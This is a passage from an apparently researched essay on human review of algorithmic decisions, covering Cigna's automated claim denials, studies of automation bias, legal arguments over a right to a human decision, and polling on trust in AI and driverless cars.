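Few patients were likely to get the mistakes corrected, since Cigna estimated that 5 percent would appeal. One patient who did appeal, a doctor, had been billed $350 for a vitamin D test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although the test itself showed the deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna about seven months after the test.

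Consequences for Cigna have been slow. ProPublica reported that in May 2023 a U.S. House committee asked for the company's documents, several state regulators said they would look more closely, and two bodies that accredit health insurers opened investigations. The committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of advance approval, and about 80 percent of the appealed denials were overturned. Those plans are a different product, so the figure doesn't show how many PXDX denials were wrong.

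Patients also sued Cigna, and at the end of March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case go ahead. Their health plans required a medical director to determine whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its directors met this requirement when they used the algorithm. The judge thought that this reading let the algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which contradicted the plans' plain language, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He decided only that the claim was plausible, not whether Cigna had done what the patients alleged. He also dismissed their claims for the benefits themselves, with permission to amend them, and removed three patients whose claims had not gone through PXDX.

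In August 2026 the two sides were still collecting evidence. They report in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and they propose that the patients ask by 29 October for permission to sue as a class. The court has scheduled the trial for November 2027. A verdict would therefore come more than four years after the report and more than five after the denials, and a company can keep whatever a nominal review saves in the meantime. A second class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

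### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A reviewer who has six minutes, the whole file and the authority to disagree may still trust the software too readily and miss its mistakes. The European Commission was worried about this automation bias in 1992.

Psychologists first studied overreliance on automated advice in aviation. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some also had a computer that prompted them to act, and they knew that the gauges were reliable and that the computer could be wrong. When the computer gave no alert about a problem that the gauges showed, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those who had only the gauges. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds followed the recommendation.

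Wrong advice from a computer misleads professionals too. In *Automation Bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the medical evidence and found that such advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were correct in about 82 percent of cases when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to about 20 percent.

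Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave an AI too little weight, but a reviewer can discount good advice on average and still be misled by bad advice. A good reviewer has to tell the two apart, and trusting the system more or trusting it less in every case doesn't help her do that.

Legislators have mostly assumed that human reviewers can oversee algorithms effectively. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found little support for this assumption. He argues that such policies also do harm, because having a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets an agency blame a front-line worker for mistakes that began with its choice of software. He wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence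 for public approval.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would spend longer justifying an algorithm before adopting it, but might then need fewer people to check each decision, which could reduce delay later. This seems to work better for errors that affect thousands of people than for a mistake in one unusual file.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people and software correct each other. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI improved the results when people were the better judges, but adding a person made them worse when the AI was better.

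The second finding is awkward for laws that require review, since companies mostly want to automate where the software is already more accurate. Simple arithmetic shows how a careful reviewer can do so little good. Let $e$ be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, $c$ the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and $w$ the share of correct decisions that she spoils. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

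$$e\,c > (1-e)\,w.$$

Suppose the invented lender's software gets 2 percent of decisions wrong, and the reviewers correct half of those mistakes but wrongly overturn 1 percent of the correct decisions. On 10,000 applications, they correct 100 mistakes and introduce 98, so 1,000 hours of work leave the lender with two fewer mistakes. If the software got 10 percent of decisions wrong, the same reviewers would correct 500 mistakes and introduce 90, leaving 410 fewer.

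Reviewers who wait for customers to ask do much better in this example, because customers direct them to likely mistakes. Suppose that 40 percent of the 75 daily requests concern real mistakes, close to the share of complaints that platforms reversed. If reviewers correct half of those 30 mistakes, they fix 15 in 25 hours of work. The other 185 mistakes remain uncorrected, and many of the people affected may not know that a mistake was made.

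Vaccaro and colleagues' averages don't settle what a law should require. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly scored overall accuracy, so a reviewer who prevented one catastrophe but made two trivial mistakes would count as harmful. Participants also usually saw the same information as the AI, so the experiments mostly leave out the advantage of a reviewer who can phone the customer.

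Language models may make the reviewer's job harder because they give fluent reasons even for wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases, with ChatGPT recommendations they were free to consult or ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the others.

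Hiring shows a similar effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates using simulated language-model recommendations. Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, people followed them in up to 90 percent of cases, so they mostly passed on the bias that human review is supposed to protect applicants from.

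### Training, workload and judging first

There is only modest evidence that training, the usual remedy for automation bias, works. The doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Practice with failures may work better than instruction. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with only 24 participants, some of whom experienced the system's mistakes during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk.

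A limit on workload addresses the cause more directly, at least where reviewers miss mistakes because they are rushed. If the invented lender promised six minutes for each refusal, it would need its 22 reviewers, and their cost would show in its budget. But a minimum review time can't make anyone pay attention. A clerk who has agreed with the software 2,000 times in a row may spend the six minutes thinking about something else.

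A company can test whether human review is only nominal by planting mistakes. Airport security does this when it shows baggage screeners fictional images of weapons among the real X-rays. A lender could add 50 files with known errors to each reviewer's monthly queue and count how many the reviewer catches. This is more informative than the number of overrides, which is low both when the software is excellent and when the reviewer isn't paying attention. Regulators could ask for the result, since it is hard to argue that a reviewer who catches 3 of 50 is meaningfully involved.

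Reviewers can also judge the case before they see the software's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach, as well as making people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. However, participants liked the designs less, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

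A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the software's answer does all the work that the software was supposed to save. A lender could use this method for the 1,500 refusals, or for a random sample to measure how often its staff and its software disagree. The method is harder to use for review on request, because the reviewer knows from the complaint that the application was refused. The lender could avoid this by removing the decision from each file and mixing the 75 requests with 75 new applications, so that the reviewer doesn't know which ones were refused. At 20 minutes each, the new applications would add 25 hours of review a day, for a total of 50 hours, a third of the time that prior review of the refusals takes.

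## Reasons for a right to a human decision

Human review is slow and expensive, and reviewers often miss the software's mistakes. A right to it therefore needs a reason that holds even when an agency could serve most people better without it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, recounts a case that seems to supply one. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The software had flagged her by mistake, and the error was found only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

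People draw at least four arguments for a right to a human decision from cases like Taylor's. A person may catch mistakes that software misses. Taylor may be owed a judgment by someone who can understand it and answer for it. She can contest the decision only if there is somebody to persuade. And because officials differ, a flaw in one of them doesn't count against her with all the others.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks that no argument of this kind justifies a general right. He also points out that the right has content only if it means that a person exercises judgment after the software has dealt with the case, because people already design every such system, choose its data and maintain it.

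### Catching the software's mistakes

Software sometimes makes a wrong decision because its data leave out a relevant fact or contain a false one. A person who looks into the case can discover the error. If people are entitled to have such mistakes corrected, it seems to follow that they are entitled to have a person look into their case.

All of this fits Taylor's case, but Huq doubts that it fits most others. Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, and he cites research in which probation officers made a risk-assessment tool less accurate by overriding it. Reversing a correct refusal can also hurt other people, since a benefit paid to someone who doesn't qualify may leave less for someone who does. He also doesn't accept that everyone is entitled to a correct result. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which allows some wrongful convictions. He thinks Taylor's complaint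 should depend on whether the system that judged her was flawed, and a mistake in her case doesn't prove that it was.

He also worries about who appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents whose children rightly received low grades. If these parents file most of the appeals and fallible reviewers give in to some of them, more grades end up wrong. This argument is weaker where complaints point to real mistakes, as many complaints to the large online platforms seem to.

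Whether review reduces mistakes therefore depends on the software, the reviewers and the people who complain. That makes accuracy a weak basis for a right, because an agency could escape the duty by showing that its reviewers do more harm than good. Requiring human decisions can also make results worse. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using software that was very good at finding defective water pipes and returned to human choices, which found far fewer. The Flint decisions were about pipes, however, and the remaining arguments for a right concern what an agency owes to people, such as an explanation.

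### Someone who understands and can answer for it

When a benefits office refuses a claim, it judges the claimant's situation, and the claimant may lose their home as a result. Whoever makes that judgment should understand what it means for the claimant and be answerable for it. Software can do neither, so a person has to decide.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend something close to the last premise. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. They accept that people often review algorithmic output badly, but don't think human failings make machines fit to make these decisions.

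Huq replies that a human decision can be less dignified than an automated one. A claimant may have to expose her problems to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. She avoids this with an impersonal system. The job applicants in the Philippines reported gender discrimination less often after an AI interview than after a human one, which lends this argument some support. Huq adds that other people's minds are black boxes too, and that an ordinary defendant can find a court as baffling as an algorithm.

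But an official can answer for a decision even if nobody can see how her mind reached it. She can give a reason, a court can compare it with the file, and a superior can discipline her if it was false. The problem for the argument is that a director can also answer for software she chose, without reading any claims. Taylor therefore needs the demand for understanding if someone is to consider her case, because answerability only gives her someone to blame or sue.

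A clerk who approves whatever appears on her screen meets neither demand. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* points out that the applicant then still has no decision-maker to appeal to. So this argument supports only meaningful human involvement, and nominal review may be worse than no review.

Some claimants want mercy rather than a correction. Huq thinks this can't support a right, since by definition nobody can demand mercy. That is true, but a person can have a right to ask for what she has no right to receive. Prisoners, for example, may petition for a pardon even though they have no right to one.

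Huq concedes that machines should not make decisions that require ethical or morally charged judgments, so his disagreement with Solove and Matsumi is partly about which decisions those are. On a single claim, a benefits office may have to decide whether the claimant's income is under the limit, which isn't a moral question, and whether she had a good enough reason for missing an appointment, which may well be one.

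### Someone who can be persuaded

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought that adjudication is distinctive because the affected person takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour. This suggests another argument for a human decision. Contesting a decision means offering reasons to change it, and those reasons can change it only if whoever decides can respond to them, including ones that nobody foresaw. Software that applies a fixed model can't do this, so a right to contest is empty unless a person hears the case.

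Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Recent American proposals had focused on regulating whole systems, mostly in advance, and Kaminski and Urban want the individual right added to such rules. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, likewise base the right to an explanation of AI used in courts on the value of being able to contest a decision.

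A right to contest a decision amounts to a right to a human decision only if no one but a human can be persuaded. Huq argues that persuasion often has no role anyway. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour leaves nothing to argue about, unlike an instruction to drive reasonably. Where the law lists the facts that count, any other consideration is irrelevant, whoever hears it. Huq is right about that, but people also argue about what the listed facts are. If a benefit depends on monthly income, a claimant may say that $400 from her sister was a loan, and somebody has to decide whether to believe her and whether the rule treats loans as income.

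He also objects that if complaints reveal a gap in the data, the agency should repair the system for everyone instead of correcting one file at a time. He fears that individual review will delay the repair. It could, if managers correct the file and do nothing more, but a claimant whose rent is due on Friday can't wait for a new model.

The premise about software is the most likely to fail. In 2022, Chen and colleagues doubted that machines understood language, and cited a test in which stray ungrammatical text cut the accuracy of some systems from over 75 percent to 7 percent. Those systems are long out of date. Today's language models can respond to an explanation about a loan from a sister with questions and a revised answer. But a model might change its answer whenever someone insists, even if the reason is bad. An agency could test this by giving the system good and bad arguments for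 the same claim and checking which ones change the result. If only the good ones did, it would be hard to say what a persuadable official adds, except for people who also want to be understood.

### Officials who err differently

Suppose 10,000 people who qualify for a benefit apply for it. Officials wrongly refuse 10 percent of them, more or less at random. A new system makes half as many mistakes, but all 500 affect the 1,000 applicants with irregular earnings, such as fruit pickers and cleaners.

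| | Officials | System |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused, out of 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Of the 9,000 with regular earnings | 900 | 0 |
| Of the 1,000 with irregular earnings | 100 | 500 |
| Still refused if all of them apply again | 100 | 500 |

The last row assumes that each new application goes to a different official, who also errs 10 percent of the time, while the system gives the same file the same answer. The system makes half as many mistakes as the officials at first, but leaves five times as many uncorrected after one more attempt.

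A more general argument for keeping human decision-makers is that officials differ, so they make different mistakes. Someone wrongly refused by one official may succeed with another, and the mistakes don't fall mainly on one group. A single system used everywhere would have neither advantage.

Its first premise is doubtful, because officials read the same manual and may share the same prejudices. If a second official repeated half of the wrongful refusals, 500 people would still lack the benefit after applying again, and the officials would have lost their advantage. Variation between officials is also unfair. After the US Supreme Court released federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply. Huq, who compares the guidelines to a very simple algorithm, cites research suggesting that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge might serve six months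 more. The conclusion isn't specific to humans either, because a second system that made different mistakes would also give the fruit picker another chance, although two systems trained on the same records may well make mistakes about the same people.

The benefits office would make fewer mistakes if it adopted the system, but the 2021 chapter *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* rejects deciding on that basis alone. It argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if a calculation shows that they would be better off. The irregular earners have a stronger complaint, because they would be worse off. Their risk of a wrongful refusal would rise from 10 percent to 50 percent so that everyone else's could fall to zero.

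Huq would call this a problem of equality, to be judged separately from any right to a human decision. Returning the decisions to officials would only bring back the larger number of mistakes. His argument has merit, because concentrated mistakes are easier to fix. Changing how the system treats irregular earnings might remove most of the 500 mistakes, while 1,000 scattered ones would need many separate fixes.

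To find the flaw, however, someone has to re-examine refused claims, because the office doesn't otherwise learn that a refused claimant was eligible. The office should re-examine a random sample of refusals, but complaints from fruit pickers would point to the problem sooner. A right to contest can therefore supply the evidence for the general repair that Huq prefers, which is a good reason to have both.

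### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. In statistics, forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. Huq's proposed right also covers due process, privacy and equality, and people could enforce it in court. He limits his case to governments that give people benefits or use force against them, so he isn't directly discussing car lenders. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

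This would help the fruit pickers more than a right to an official who errs 10 percent of the time, if someone could prove the flaw. Proof would require data on thousands of claims, which a single claimant doesn't have. A court would also have to choose a standard of equality because, as Huq acknowledges, the common measures of wrongful refusals can't all be equal across groups at once. The right does little for Taylor if the background check works well in general. An error in her own case wouldn't be enough to give her a claim, and nobody would have to listen to her.

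In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) examines how people have justified new rights in international human rights law and identifies three criteria: moral claims, an analysis of the problem the right would solve, and broad political support. He calls these criteria mostly descriptive. They can be used to judge whether a right to a human decision resembles rights that states already recognise, but not whether states were wise to recognise those rights. A right to a human decision could therefore meet Shany's criteria and still lack the kind of justification that Huq looks for.

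Political support, the easiest of the three to check, is mixed. Italy and California have recently required a human decision in some employment matters, while Britain has dropped prior review for most automated decisions.

*A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, a later post from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, extends Shany's reasoning from decisions to human contact in general, but grants that not every personal preference deserves to be a right. Huq suspects that the demand for human review is little more than an aesthetic preference about how one deals with the state, which the next generation may not share.

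### Whether people find machine judges unfair

Experiments can show what people value in a human decision. In September 2020, Chen and colleagues asked 1,710 people, chosen to represent the American population, to read one story about John Smith, a 25-year-old who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter. In every version, he was refused. The story varied at random in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether he could trace how the decision was made. The decision-maker was always described as highly competent. Participants rated how fair the procedure was on a scale from 1 to 7.

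On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower. The averages for each story follow from the study's published estimates.

| Story | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, decided in arbitration | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap looks larger where more was at stake, but the differences between the stories could be due to chance. Participants also thought an algorithm that sentenced John to prison was fairer than a human arbitrator who denied him a refund. Different people read different stories, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the type of procedure can matter more to people than whether a human runs it.

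In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58 between the fairness ratings of the human judge and the algorithm. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 and a traceable decision by 0.30, each about half the gap. Both helped the algorithm about as much as they helped the human judge, even though John's hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. An algorithm with both features was rated about as fair as a human judge with neither, but a human judge with both was again rated fairer than the algorithm.

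Participants also rated the decision-maker's accuracy and thoroughness, how well it understood John, and whether he would feel that he had had a say. Chen and colleagues estimate that beliefs about accuracy account for 29 percent of the gap, thoroughness for 27 percent, understanding for 12 percent, and having a say for only 2 percent. If that is right, most of the explained part of the public's objection is about mistakes, and a better track record could overcome it. The estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which is a strong assumption that the data can't confirm. The participants were also judging a stranger's case, and someone denied bail herself might care much more about being heard.

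Most real systems leave a person formally in charge. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 people, adding a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. According to NJB's talk announcement of the same title, the human's review was either thorough or brief. Even minimal review eliminated the fairness gap. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rate decisions by a human and an AI together much like decisions by a human alone.

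The paper on the 2026 experiments calls the danger "human-washing", because a human who hardly looks at a case can make a flawed system seem legitimate. The results also undermine perceived fairness as a reason for the right. If a law required human involvement only because people find it fairer, a clerk with a few seconds per file would be enough. All the arguments for the right that survive scrutiny require the clerk to do more than that.

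### Which reasons survive better software

Catching mistakes becomes a weaker reason for a right to a human decision as software improves. The invented lender's reviewers correct half of the software's mistakes but spoil 1 percent of its correct decisions, so they barely help when it gets 2 percent of decisions wrong. If it got 1 percent of 10,000 decisions wrong, they would correct 50 mistakes and introduce 99. Review on request remains useful for longer, but there are also fewer mistakes for it to catch as software improves.

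The argument from variety weakens more unevenly as systems improve. A system's average error rate can halve repeatedly while the remaining mistakes still fall on fruit pickers.

The arguments that a decision-maker should understand the person and be open to persuasion don't depend on the error rate. A system that is wrong in one case in a million still can't answer to a claimant for its decision, and an accurate forecast of her case doesn't address an argument she never had the chance to make. The argument from persuasion could weaken if software learns to recognise good reasons that nobody anticipated. The argument from understanding would last longer, because it rests on what a decision-maker is and not only on what it can do. For the same reason, it is the hardest to defend to anyone who cares only about results.

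The two reasons also support different laws. The chance to persuade justifies human review on request, with enough time for the reviewer to listen, because someone who has nothing to say loses little by not being heard. If people are owed judgment by someone who understands, they shouldn't have to ask for it, at least when they could lose their job or their liberty. This justifies human review before a decision takes effect. Legislators who defend either kind of law only as a protection against mistakes give companies a good argument for repeal once the software makes fewer mistakes.

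## Whether distrust fades with familiarity

The claim that distrust of algorithms fades with familiarity could mean three things. A credit analyst might trust her software more after using it for a year, the public might trust such software more as it spreads, or more people might use it whether or not they trust it. Any of these can be true without the others. Passengers might grow to trust driverless taxis while the rest of the country fears them as much as before, and many people regularly use chatbots that worry them.

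### Forty rounds with a forecasting computer

Participants in the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion chose between a model and a human only once. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) let 143 German students choose 40 times. In each round, the students saw four figures that influenced a share price. They could either predict for themselves whether the price would rise or fall, or leave the forecast to a computer.

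The students knew that the computer was right 70 percent of the time, and had to answer test questions about this before starting. Someone who guesses is right about half the time. Each correct forecast paid 50 cents, so a student could expect to earn €14 by always using the computer and €10 by always guessing. After every round, students learned how the price had moved, how much they had earned, and how much they would have earned by always using the computer.

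In the first five rounds, students chose the computer 25 percent of the time. This rose to 42 percent in the next five rounds and 49 percent in rounds 16 to 20. It barely rose after that, reaching 51 percent in the last five rounds. Experience doubled the use of the computer, but students still rejected it about half the time, even after seeing what they lost by doing so.

Guessing cost only 10 cents a round on average, so some students may have thought it worth the price. Five students consistently worked out the forecasts by hand, which was as accurate as using the computer but much more work. All the students received feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice without feedback would have had the same effect.

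*Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* examines 221,000 decisions about insulin doses by patients with diabetes. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but their use of it rose by more after they made a mistake themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found the opposite in 2015, when people lost confidence in a model faster than in themselves. A laboratory experiment in the newer paper reproduced both results. People judged the algorithm more harshly than themselves when they decided once, but judged themselves more harshly when they decided repeatedly. Most professionals who work with an algorithm use it repeatedly, so the 2015 result probably overstates how long a single mistake would put them off.

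### When people never learn who was right

Outside an experiment, people often don't find out whether the advice they took was correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

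Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, while others never did. The table shows how many adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's own answer to the fifth question | Learned the right answers? | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
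| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the right answers relied much less on an AI that had misled them. Among those who didn't, the AI's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance. Almost half of them still gave up a correct answer they had been sure of after advice from an AI that had been wrong every time. In the experiment where participants were unsure and got no feedback, they noticed that the misleading AI was wrong more often than the accurate one but followed it just as much.

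Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation, and that this reliance mostly fell when people saw mistakes. They had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the AI more once it had proved reliable. A further experiment compared an AI with human advisers, and all participants learned the right answers. In first conversations when the adviser disagreed with them, the AI persuaded 83 percent of participants and the human advisers persuaded 50 percent.

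By the last conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90 percent, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55 percent. The figures for human advisers were 51 and 45 percent. Mistakes seem to have reduced the AI's persuasiveness more, as the 2015 experiments would suggest, but even the AI that was wrong half the time was about as persuasive as a human adviser.

These experiments used an AI that was instructed to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to say false things. People might find it easier to resist an ordinary assistant that makes unintentional mistakes. The students with the forecasting computer initially relied on it too little, whereas these participants relied on the AI a lot from the start. One likely reason is that the students knew from the beginning that their computer was wrong 30 percent of the time, and it gave them no arguments.

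Using a system seems to bring an individual's trust closer to what the system deserves, if they find out how its advice turned out. Trust rises in a good system that people underrate and falls in a bad one. Use without feedback has much less effect. A credit analyst gets feedback late, since most of the defaults in Khoei's data came after the first year, and she never learns whether applicants the software refused would have repaid. After a year with the software, her distrust or excessive trust may have changed little.

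### People who know less about AI

Using AI may also teach people how it works, which could make it somewhat less appealing. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. They attribute this to a sense of magic. A chatbot that writes a poem may inspire less awe in someone who knows that it predicts one word after another.

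Two findings fit this account. Qin and colleagues found more aversion to algorithms in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting the AI's arguments, although this may reflect how they treat any argument more than what they know.

Surveys about driverless cars suggest the opposite. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, describe a national survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026. People with a graduate degree were about three times as likely to feel comfortable in or around such cars as people with no more than a high school education. But a graduate degree doesn't necessarily teach people how AI works, and graduates also tend to have higher incomes and were more likely to have ridden in a driverless car. The two results can both be true if knowledge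 of AI and years at university affect attitudes differently.

Tully and colleagues compared people who know different amounts about AI, so their finding doesn't show that learning about AI made anybody less willing to use it. It is still a reason to doubt that a lender can overcome distrust by teaching its customers how credit scoring works.

### More use, but no less concern

Measuring whether the public has become more trusting requires asking the same question year after year. The meta-analyses of algorithm aversion are a poor substitute because later experiments test different systems on different tasks. The Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026)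 reports Pew's figures on ChatGPT, which come from separate surveys.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Concern jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. In the three years since, it has hardly moved, while the share of adults who have used ChatGPT has more than doubled. Pew changed the wording slightly in both series, but neither change affects the main pattern. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and before 2026 it put the ChatGPT question only to people who had heard of ChatGPT.

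Young adults use chatbots the most, but they have become more worried about AI, the opposite of what would be expected if use reduced concern. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, who use chatbots less, it fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. Figures for each age group are less precise than those for the whole sample, but a 24-point rise among the young is too large to be noise.

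But people can worry about AI and still trust its answers. In the June 2026 survey, 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among those under 30, the figure rose from 61 to 73 percent. A 24-year-old may be worried because she has seen how well a chatbot does the work she trained for. The Pew series is therefore evidence against the idea that people warm to AI as it spreads, but it can't show whether they have come to think it more accurate.

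It also cannot show how people reacted to the security incidents involving AI agents that made news from July 2026, because the latest survey ended on 28 June. Driverless cars have a longer record of accidents and of surveys taken before and after them.

### Ten years of fear of driverless cars

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks people whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In 2016, 75 percent said yes, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). The figure was 78 percent in early 2017, according to Gajanan's *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (2017). The table adds later results from news reports of the surveys.

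| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Accidents seem to explain one of the increases. Fear of self-driving cars rose by 10 points in the months around March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* mentions several high-profile crashes in that period, two of them fatal. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports that fear had barely fallen a year later and that AAA still blamed accidents. By 2022, fear was well below its level before the Uber crash.

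The largest increase came afterwards and is harder to connect to a particular accident. The share of respondents afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. In the 2023 survey, 22 percent wrongly expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision.

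Fear has fallen since then, but perhaps not by much. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that 61 percent of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in January 2025, down from 66 percent a year earlier. Kelley Blue Book puts the 2025 survey's margin of error at 4.4 points. Two surveys of that size can differ by about 6 points by chance, so the fall might not be real. The 2025 figure is also almost the same as the late 2017 figure, from before the public could hail a driverless taxi anywhere outside a trial. AAA's figures for trust have changed even less. In 2025, 13 percent of drivers would have trusted a self-driving car to carry them, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, compared with 15 percent in 2022.

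### San Francisco and the people who have ridden

Opinion has changed far more in San Francisco, where driverless taxis are common. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support for allowing them rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51 to 29 percent. GrowSF is an advocacy group, so its polls deserve some caution. But a later San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters also found more approval than disapproval, according to Mass Transit, with 42 percent calling self-driving cars a good thing, 18 percent reacting negatively and 39 percent having mixed feelings.

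Seeing the cars every day can't fully explain the change in opinion, since they were already on the city's streets when most residents opposed them. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes some of the earlier scepticism to incidents, particularly those involving cars from Waymo's rival Cruise. The most common reason supporters gave in 2025 was that the cars drive more safely than people. Residents may have been responding to a better safety record. If so, another bad accident could reverse much of the change.

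Batur and Pendyala found that only 7 percent of American adults had ridden in a self-driving car. Of these, 72 percent said they would be comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21 percent of everyone else. Much of this gap probably existed before the rides, because people who are afraid of driverless taxis don't order them. AAA's surveys of driver-assistance features have the same problem. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that drivers who had such features were 68 percent more likely to trust them, but some had presumably bought the features because they already trusted them.

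Even if riding caused the whole 51-point gap, it would affect only 7 percent of adults and raise the national share who feel comfortable by less than 4 points, a change AAA's surveys could easily miss. So steady national fear doesn't show that riding has no effect, and we can't use the national figures to test for one until many more people have ridden.

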